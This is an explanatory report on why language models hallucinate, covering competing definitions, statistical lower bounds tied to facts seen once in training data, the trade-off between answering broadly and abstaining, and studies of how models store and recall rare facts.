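# Hallucination in language models on complex tasks, and the role of reliable training data

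## What hallucination and reliable data mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. It hallucinates when it presents as fact a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by its sources. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

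Hallucinating a birthday does little harm, but the same fault matters more in a long piece of work, such as a legal brief, a computer program or a treatment plan. Such work contains dozens of specific claims, some on subjects very few people have written about, and later claims depend on earlier ones. The fault comes partly from the text the model learned from and partly from how developers then train and grade it.

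### From corpus to sentence

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, software cuts a very large body of text (the corpus) into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model tries to predict each token from those before it. The training procedure keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. The result is a base model. It gives a probability to any next token and so, by multiplication, to any whole text:

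p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

That formula has no term for truth. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the corpus contains only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false. Training updates the weights in the same way whether a sentence gives the right date or the wrong one.

In the next stage, post-training, developers train the base model further on sample dialogues, on people's preferences between rival answers, or on rewards for solving problems. This turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions, and developers often use it to reduce hallucination. Post-training can favour true answers when the grader has access to the correct answer. But grading covers only a sample of what users will later ask, and the trained model is still a set of weights that produces probabilities.

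When someone types a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Take the words "Adam Kalai was born on". Grammar makes it nearly certain that a date follows. Which date is another matter: if the corpus never settled it, the probability spreads thinly over the calendar, and the software picks a date all the same. Nothing in this loop looks the answer up. The model has only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its weights alone. (Many products now add retrieval, which fetches documents and places them in the model's input. The model then predicts from a longer input, but it still predicts.)

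A model's probabilities may be sensible even when it states something false. A model is calibrated if its confidence, stated or implied, matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other figure she gives. This is a weaker requirement than it sounds. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that a model with no knowledge of the language can pass a minimal calibration test by giving every text the same probability. Similarly, a model that has no idea which of 365 dates is correct is calibrated if it gives each a probability of 1/365, but if it then states one of them as fact, it will be wrong 364 times in 365.

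A model would protect the reader there by abstaining, that is, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI therefore sorts responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) also separates hedged answers ("I am not sure but maybe") from hallucination. Unlike a confident falsehood, a hedged answer gives the reader a reason to check it.

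### What the word covers

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed as models have taken on new tasks. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. Both uses were based on faithfulness to a source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) still treated faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination and distinguished it from factuality, which is agreement with the world.

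This arrangement doesn't work as well for chatbots, because people ask them many questions without providing a source document. Liu and colleagues give an example of the resulting confusion, in which a model reads a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarization researcher might well call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might call it correct.

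Researchers now use "hallucination" in two ways. Kalai and colleagues count any plausible falsehood, whatever its source. Under the narrower definition, a statement is a hallucination only if it conflicts with, or is unsupported by, the model's training data and input. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) defend this definition in *HalluLens* with the example of a model whose training data stops in September 2023. Asked about the latest Summer Olympics, it answers "Tokyo", although the 2024 Paris Games have since taken place. The answer is false but agrees with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. In *HalluHard*, a test of long conversations, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) also exclude errors caused by stale data, as well as reasoning errors such as 1+1=3.

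There is a decent case for the narrow usage. A statement can in principle be checked against the model's own sources, whereas deciding whether it is true of the world requires an outside authority, and on some subjects authorities disagree. Unsupported claims and outdated facts also need different remedies. A model can make fewer unsupported claims by abstaining more often, without gaining any knowledge, but correcting an outdated fact requires new information.

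Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues build their questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have picked up a statement from somewhere else, so a conflict with Wikipedia proves little. They make models cite sources and then check the citations, which is a workable but imperfect substitute for inspecting the training data.

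A more basic objection to the narrow definition concerns training data. Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as hallucinated if any part of the training data supports it. Under that definition, false data could hardly ever cause a hallucination, which would rule out one of the main questions about reliable data. This report therefore uses "hallucination" in the wide sense and notes where a study uses the narrow one. It counts reasoning errors, meaning wrong inferences or calculations from correct material, separately wherever a study does.

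These notes are needed because papers use the term "hallucination" inconsistently. Kim and colleagues audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate, but only four reported doing so in their own work.

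Hallucinations differ in what they contradict. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question and has only one D. Researchers call an error that contradicts the prompt an intrinsic hallucination. The wrong birthdays are extrinsic hallucinations, because they can be checked only against facts outside the prompt. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2023) draws a similar distinction between "faithfulness" and "factuality" hallucinations. An answer can be right by one standard and wrong by the other. In another Olympic example from Bang and colleagues, a document in the prompt places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" would be factually correct but would contradict the document.

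Some researchers would rather drop the word "hallucination", since a model perceives nothing. A common alternative is "confabulation", the clinical term for patients filling gaps in memory with false accounts, without intending to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a more precise metaphor would help researchers and the public to understand these systems. Models resemble these patients only in outward behaviour; *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* stresses that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

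The newer term, "confabulation", also has conflicting meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D). Kim and colleagues use the word only for errors that no rewording or change of settings corrects. They would call the wrong sotorasib answer a "semantic illusion", since another run gets it right. It seems safer to use "confabulation" only when reporting a study that uses it.

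### What makes training data reliable

"Reliable training data" is also a loose term. Training text is reliable on a topic if it covers the topic, repeats the information often enough for the model to learn it, and is correct.

Coverage fails when the corpus contains nothing on the subject. For example, a person's birthday may not appear on any page the developers collected. Birthdays are arbitrary facts that follow no rule, so a model cannot work one out from the other things it has learned.

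A fact can appear in the training data too rarely for a model to learn it reliably. Kalai and colleagues contrast Einstein's birthday, which many texts mention and models seldom get wrong, with a date that appears only once, in an obituary. Fan and colleagues similarly suspect that models handle the titles of research papers better than their contents because titles recur across the web, while the details appear only in the full text. It is less clear how much repetition is enough. References to books and articles also appear on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies, yet they have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing these references.

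Text can cover a topic and repeat a claim many times but still be incorrect. Many people have wrongly written, for example, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A model that has learned this claim from them may repeat it every time, rather than varying its answer as in the birthday example. A page that was correct when it was written can also become false data once the facts change.

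The reliability of a corpus always depends on the subject, so the same corpus can be an excellent source on Einstein and a useless one on his neighbours. Kalai and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that pretraining would lead to some hallucination even if every sentence in the corpus were true.

### One memo, four errors

Suppose that a hospital doctor asks a model for a two-page memo on treating a rare disease under the national guideline. The memo reads well, but four things in it are wrong.

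| In the memo | In fact | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| A 2019 trial of drug A, with authors and a journal | No such trial exists | Hallucination: invented citation |
| The guideline, cited for a blood test every two weeks | The guideline exists and advises blood tests, but gives no interval | Hallucination: real citation, invented content |
| A starting dose of 20 mg for drug A | An earlier edition gave 20 mg; the current one gives 10 mg | Hallucination in the wide sense only: outdated fact |
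| Drug B as first treatment, after correct statements that the guideline reserves B for patients whom A has failed and that this patient has never taken A | The recommendation contradicts the two facts before it | Reasoning error |

The doctor can catch the invented trial by searching for it. The blood test error is harder to catch because the cited guideline exists, and only someone who reads it will notice that the interval is missing. Fan and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if either the reference or the content fails verification. In one real case of the second kind, a model cited SimpleQA, an existing set of test questions, and described it as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although its creators had asked for answers that do not change over time. Sparse training data is a likely cause of both citation errors in the memo. Few trials of a rare disease exist for a model to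 learn about, and a guideline's name appears on many more pages than its schedule of blood tests.

The dose is a different sort of failure, since the model may have reproduced its training data faithfully, so it doesn't count as a hallucination in the narrow usage. This distinction doesn't help a patient who receives twice the current dose, but it matters for repairing the system. The remedy is to give the model the new edition, and training it to be more cautious about rare facts might not correct the error at all. The classification also depends on the prompt. If the doctor had pasted in the current guideline, 20 mg would contradict the input and count as a hallucination in either usage.

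More text about the disease would not correct the choice of drug B. Both facts are right, and the memo contains everything the doctor needs to spot the mistake. Still, the recommendation is a plausible falsehood, and a study that counts false statements regardless of their cause will count it as a hallucination. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) explicitly includes logically contradictory content in its definition. A grader using that definition would find four hallucinations in this memo, compared with two under the definition of Fan and colleagues.

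## Why scarce data leads to errors

There is a statistical argument that a base model would hallucinate even if every sentence in its corpus were true. The argument starts with a problem much older than language models, which is how to judge from a sample what the sample has missed.

### Facts that appear once

I. J. Good published the Good–Turing estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It uses the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample to estimate the probability that the next observation will be something new.

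Suppose a corpus has 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are singletons, meaning that the corpus gives that person's birthday only once. If the developers collected one more mention from the same source, there would be an estimated 20% chance (200/1,000) that it concerned somebody whose birthday the corpus lacks.

The share of mentions that are singletons, meaning the only mention of a person's birthday, estimates the chance that the next mention will give a birthday not already in the data. If one of the 1,000 mentions is removed at random, the other 999 lack that person's birthday only if the removed mention was a singleton, and 200 of the 1,000 are. The removed mention stands in for the next one to arrive, so the estimated chance is 20%.

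The estimate is rough for small samples. An estimate from 1,000 mentions lies within about 16 percentage points of the true figure with 95% confidence, according to a formula that Kalai and colleagues take from earlier work. With a million mentions, the margin falls to about half a point.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) connected this estimate to hallucination. One of its examples is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People write many sentences like that, so a good predictor of text has to give them a fair amount of probability. But a sentence of this kind that a program makes up will almost certainly be false.

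The theorem concerns calibrated models, with calibration applied to whole pieces of information instead of single words. The statements that a calibrated model produces with probability z have an average frequency of z in real text. If a fifth of real birthday statements concern birthdays missing from the corpus, a calibrated model must give at least about a fifth of its probability to birthdays missing from the corpus. It cannot tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that fifth goes to falsehoods.

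With at least 99% probability over the choice of training data, they prove that

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. If half of all lunch reports appear exactly once, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the lunch reports it writes. For birthdays, oddly enough, the formula gives nothing at this level of confidence. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, and 300/364 is already 0.82. It suits lunches and citations better, since their plausible falsehoods outnumber the truths by a much larger factor.

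Much of a corpus can appear only once, even when the corpus is the size of the web. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers deliberately remove duplicates, and that in many kinds of data a constant share of items occurs once however large the dataset grows. These items are easy to overlook because most facts that come to mind are well known, but documents such as the minutes of a town meeting are full of obscure ones.

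### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and Vempala's analysis left out prompts and abstention. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues included both in an analysis that compared writing valid text with recognising it.

Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. The corpus contains only valid texts. A text x has probability p(x) in the corpus's source and p̂(x) under the trained model. The error rate, err, is the share of the model's output that falls in E.

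In a test called "Is it valid?", a classifier has to label texts as valid or erroneous. Each text is equally likely to be a valid text drawn from p or an error picked uniformly at random from E. The classifier's error rate, err_iiv, is the share of texts it labels wrongly, which is 1/2 for random guessing.

Any language model can sit this test. The rule is to label x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and to label it erroneous otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that for every model

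err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid texts to errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. The examiner presents any particular falsehood with probability 1/(2|E|), while the model writes each falsehood above the threshold with probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice as often. So these falsehoods add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

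Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. The examiner draws each of them with probability p(x)/2, so twice their contribution to err_iiv is the share of real text below the threshold. The share of the model's output below the threshold differs from this by at most δ. Valid texts can make up only a small part of that output, because there are at most |V| of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

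Suppose users ask a model for birthdays, and 80% of their questions concern people whose birthdays it has learned perfectly. The other 20% concern people missing from the corpus, and for them the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold for birthday questions is 1/364, since each has 364 wrong answers.

| Quantity | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| err_iiv | 0.1 | For the missing 20%, every date falls below the threshold, so the classifier rejects the true date, which makes up half of the test |
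| \|V\|/\|E\| | 0.003 | One right date to 364 wrong ones |
| δ | 0 | The texts above the threshold are the learned birthdays, which make up 80% of the real answers and 80% of the model's |
| Lower bound on err | 0.197 | 2 × 0.1 − 0.003 − 0 |
| Actual err | 0.199 | 20% of questions, wrong 364 times in 365 |

The bound is very close to the true error rate here. Pretraining tends to make δ small, which matters because the bound would be of little use if δ were usually large. Training minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over real text. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaling so that the total is still 1. They show that the slope of the loss at s = 1 has size δ. If δ were not zero, a slight change in s would still be an easy way to lower the loss.

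GPT-4 provides some evidence for this. On a multiple-choice exam, OpenAI found that the base model was well calibrated and that the model after reinforcement learning was noticeably less so. Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on multiple-choice answers isn't the same as calibration over freely written statements, which is much harder to measure.

The same reduction gives a new version of the singleton bound. For N training examples, with probability at least 99%,

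err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples that are singletons, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 appears because a question has two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove the result by treating a birthday missing from the corpus as if it were chosen at random after training, since the model has learned nothing about it. The classifier will then be wrong half the time on average, however it has labelled the dates.

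The guarantee needs a lot of data. With 1,000 mentions the third term is about 2.4, so the 20% in the earlier example is an estimate, not a guaranteed minimum. If the singleton share is 20% and calibration is perfect, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million mentions and about 19% with a billion. No one could prove a much higher minimum, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the singleton share. The algorithm memorises every answer in the corpus and picks at random for the rest.

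### Why base models can spell

Misspellings also count as errors in this framework, but base models seldom make them because err_iiv is low for spelling. A classifier that has learned English spelling can reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?" without having seen that string, because it breaks patterns that recur in millions of sentences. Birthdays follow no such patterns, so learning a million of them doesn't help a classifier classify the next one correctly.

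Kalai and Vempala contrast arbitrary facts like these with systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can work out from rules. They find no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong. Many facts fall between the two. For example, if someone eats the same lunch every day, a model that learns this pattern will hallucinate less about their lunches.

The argument also does not explain why a model contradicts a document in its own prompt. Kalai and Vempala note that a system could in principle check each statement against the document and discard the ones that fail.

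Errors can also come from a poor model, even where data is plentiful. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram model, a standard design of the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. The openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" and "his mind". But a trigram model predicts the next word only from "out of", so it must give "her" the same probability in both sentences. If "her" and "his" are the only choices and both openings are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has learned from. More generally, opt(G) is the lowest err_iiv that any model of design G can reach. When exactly one of C possible answers is right, the bound is err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt(G). In this example, C = 2 and opt(G) = 1/2, so the error rate is at least 1/2.

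Letter counting is a modern example of errors caused by a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, and one likely reason is that it receives the word as a few tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the improvement came from this reasoning rather than from more text about letters. Invented references may also result from a poor model, since few real references are likely to appear only once in the training data.

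### What the bounds depend on

The lower bound depends most on calibration. Suppose the model in the birthday example replies "I don't know" to the 20% of questions it can't answer, and so makes no errors. If the corpus always gives a date, this reply never occurs there, yet it makes up 20% of the model's output and lies above the threshold. δ therefore rises to 0.2, which exactly cancels 2·err_iiv and removes the lower bound. But miscalibration alone doesn't prevent errors. A model that answers "1 January" for every unknown person has almost the same δ and still gets about 364 in 365 of those birthdays wrong.

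Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the corpus wouldn't necessarily have the same effect, because the bound already allows for them. A calibrated model abstains about as often as the writers in its corpus did, but they were reporting gaps in their own knowledge, which may not match the model's.

The bounds also need many plausible wrong answers. For a true-or-false question |V|/|E| is 1, and the main inequality gives nothing. (The multiple-choice version still works there, and it doesn't need calibration, but it leaves out abstention.)

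Kalai and Vempala's theorem left open whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within the same framework, giving up calibration doesn't prevent hallucination in any model that says something new. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. Suppose that at most one unseen statement in 1,000 can be true and that the corpus gives no clue as to which. Then, with 95% confidence, at least 98% of the model's new output is false, whether or not the model is calibrated.

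Das and Srivastava's bound does not depend on the size of the training corpus. Under its weaker set of assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound shrinks as the corpus grows, which left open the possibility that a large enough corpus would end hallucination. In Das and Srivastava's framework, more data can reduce hallucination only if it leads the model to produce fewer statements that are not in its training data.

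The empirical check is much weaker than the theorem. It used simple models, which predict each word from the few before it, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and model judges then decided whether each new text could be a review. The share of new texts closely tracked the share that the judges rejected. However, this tested only whether the texts were plausible as reviews, and nobody checked whether they were true.

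The assumption that the corpus gives no clue about unseen statements seems to me the least realistic for science, and a recent paper drops it.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) points out that under this assumption a model could almost never make a discovery, since a discovery is an unseen statement that is true. The paper adds a "frontier" of candidate statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true, given the data. On the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, a model would produce on average one hallucination for each discovery.

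In experiments that controlled the share of singletons in materials science and genomics training data, more singletons consistently led to more discoveries. Removing singletons from a corpus to prevent hallucination might therefore also lead to fewer discoveries.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a stronger claim with different mathematics. They represent the truth as a computable function f that assigns exactly one correct output to every input. They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

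The proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. Let h₀, h₁, h₂, … be the models at every stage of training, and let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be all possible inputs. Let f, the function that gives the correct outputs, differ from h₀ on s₀, from h₁ on s₁, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one input. A variant of the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs, and no change in size, training data or prompting prevents these errors.

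For any model there is some f on which it fails, but Xu and colleagues construct that f specifically to defeat the model, and it needn't resemble anything a user would ask. The errors can also be very rare, even if there are infinitely many of them. A model that failed only on questions more than a million words long would fail on infinitely many questions, but users would hardly ever encounter one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that this kind of inevitability cannot explain the problems people have in practice.

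Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know." Xu and colleagues had already conceded that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They say their theorem is about useful models, which must eventually answer some question from outside their training data, and as soon as one does, some ground-truth function f makes that answer wrong. They also accept that the theorem does not cover systems that can consult an outside knowledge base.

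The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Even Kalai and Vempala, whose title includes "must hallucinate", warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. A system that has to answer every question will get some wrong, but it can avoid these errors if it is allowed to abstain. A database with a calculator could avoid errors this way, yet few people would want it as an assistant, so it matters how much a system can say before it makes errors.

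### Breadth against error

In the birthday example, the model that abstains answers 80% of the questions and makes no errors. If it guessed on the rest, its correct answers would rise by about 0.05 percentage points and its errors by almost 20. So small a gain doesn't justify so many errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models rewards such guessing. Guesses with an even chance of being right might be very useful to a chemist who can test each one in the laboratory.

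Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and Kalavasis and colleagues, study a more general version of this trade-off. Kalai and colleagues summarise their work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan model the problem as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language (an infinite set of strings) from a collection that the algorithm knows, then reveals that language's strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string from the language that the adversary hasn't yet shown, and it succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes. They proved that an algorithm can always succeed if the collection is countable, meaning that one could number its languages 1, 2, 3 and so on. But their algorithm may produce only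 a vanishingly small part of the language. Kleinberg and Wei later raised this fraction, called the breadth, to one half for every countable collection. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary may reveal the other half.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the algorithm keep making mistakes forever, as long as they make up no more than a fraction β of its outputs in the long run. An algorithm can then handle some uncountable collections that were impossible before. They also show that errors and breadth do not always trade off. For every β above zero and every breadth α up to one half, they construct a collection that an algorithm can handle at exactly that error rate and breadth. On that collection, the algorithm cannot gain breadth by making more errors or reduce its errors by accepting less breadth.

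It is unclear how much this matters for real models. Any collection in which each language has a finite written description is countable, so the new results concern rather unusual collections. However, one of their observations applies easily to real models. An algorithm can lower its error rate by repeating a few correct strings, even if a large fraction of the distinct strings it produces are wrong. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also analyse a version of the game that forbids repetition.

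## How models store rare facts and judge what they know

The singleton bound counts only facts that appear exactly once in the corpus, but trained models also make mistakes on many facts that appear ten or a hundred times. When developers publish the corpus, researchers can count how often a fact appears in it and compare that with how often the model answers questions about that fact correctly.

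### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Their software took about three weeks to find the names in 2.1 terabytes of text.

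The largest BLOOM model, which has 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25% of the questions that had 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had 10,000. The document counts overstate how often a fact appears, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so ten relevant documents may state the fact only three or four times.

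People who could see the necessary background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had few, because both models did badly on them. This is good evidence that relevant training documents cause higher accuracy, though it doesn't show how much each additional document contributes.

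Documents that mention a question's subject but not its answer don't seem to help a model much. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned the subject did not predict accuracy. For example, a model trained on many documents that mention a person may still not learn where that person went to school if few of them name the school.

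Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found a similar pattern without searching a corpus. They generated 14,000 questions, called PopQA, from 16 types of relation in the Wikidata database, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. They used the monthly page views of each subject's Wikipedia article to estimate how often people write about that subject. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but its strongest version answered only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects correctly. Open models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16% on those questions.

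Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. Models did well on questions about countries even when the subject was obscure, perhaps because a name often hints at a nationality. They also often answered "red" to questions about colour.

The two teams disagreed about whether larger models would help. Mallen and colleagues found that extra parameters mostly improved accuracy on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found steady gains on rare facts too, with accuracy rising by about the same amount for every tenfold increase in parameters. But the gains were so small that a model would need 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵, a thousand times lower, so neither number deserves much weight. By either estimate, matching people on rare facts looked likely to require a larger model than any company could afford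 to train.

### What newer models changed

Newer models store far more facts than those forecasts suggested. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished facts a model had not stored from facts it had stored but failed to recall.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if most of the model's answers were right on either task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two followed the article's order ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). They counted the fact as recalled if the model answered all four correctly most of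 the time.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of late 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when they had to answer immediately. Letting the models think first, by writing intermediate text before the answer, reduced these failures to 11–12%.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored if the model passes one of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four. The comparison between rare and popular facts is more convincing because it uses the same tests for both. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were as follows:

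| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain in recall from thinking | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |

Thinking seems to help mainly by letting a model recall facts already stored in its weights. In models built to think, it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. When these models failed to answer a reversed question, they could usually still pick the right answer from a list.

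So when these models answer a question about a rare fact incorrectly, they have often still stored the fact. But the test only covers facts that appear in Wikipedia articles, and the long tail extends far beyond Wikipedia. As described in the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), it also includes the procedural rules of lower courts, events in regions with little presence on the web, and languages with few written sources.

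*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested rarer facts, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. At the hard end, a model had to name a computer scientist's field and one real piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not do this reliably for researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

Across 93 open models, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, but release date made almost no difference. At a given size, Li measured a rise of only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rise would have been about 1.3 points a month if these questions followed the trend on many other benchmarks, where a small new model matches a much larger old one. One explanation is that better training methods can pack more reasoning skill into the same weights, but a model can't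 use reasoning to work out an arbitrary fact, such as the year a sports club was founded.

Li's results warrant some caution because they come from a single-author company preprint. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which may make the link between size and accuracy look more consistent than it is. Refusals also lower a model's score, so the score underestimates how many facts are stored in a model that refuses often.

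### How much fits in the weights

Web text is poorly suited to measuring how much a model can store, because nobody knows how many facts the text contains. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They trained models on biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer.

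They measured knowledge in bits, where one bit is enough to settle one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Picking a birthday out of 365 days takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. Their biographies allow S₀ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations of attributes, so each person takes log₂ S₀ ≈ 47.6 bits. For a model with P parameters trained on N people, the number of bits stored per parameter is

R = N × [log₂(N₀/e^p₁) + log₂(S₀/e^p₂)] ÷ P

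The second term in the brackets measures knowledge of the attributes. In it, p₂ is the model's average loss on a person's attributes, meaning −log of the probability it gives to the correct ones. A model that is always right and certain has a p₂ of 0 and gets credit for all 47.6 bits, while one that spreads its probability evenly over all the combinations has e^p₂ equal to S₀ and gets none. The first term measures knowledge of names, since the model also has to learn which of N₀ = 160 million possible names belong to members of the population.

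When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for different model designs and for sizes from 1 million to 500 million parameters. At that rate, a model with fewer than 300 million parameters can store ten million biographies. A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

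With 100 exposures, the figure fell to about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one statement of the fact, in any wording. A single pass through a large corpus may therefore expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times and to a minor official's employer once.

Low-quality text did more damage. In another experiment, seven-eighths of the training text was junk that contained nothing worth learning. After 100 exposures, the models then stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the junk. More exposures made up for most of this loss. The approximate capacities, in bits of useful knowledge per parameter, were:

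| Exposures per fact | Useful text only | One part useful text to seven parts junk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 300 | – | 0.3 |
| 600 | – | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.8 |

Putting the same special token in front of every useful passage also helped, reducing the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models learned without further instruction to prioritize storing text with this label. A web address at the top of a page might have a similar effect.

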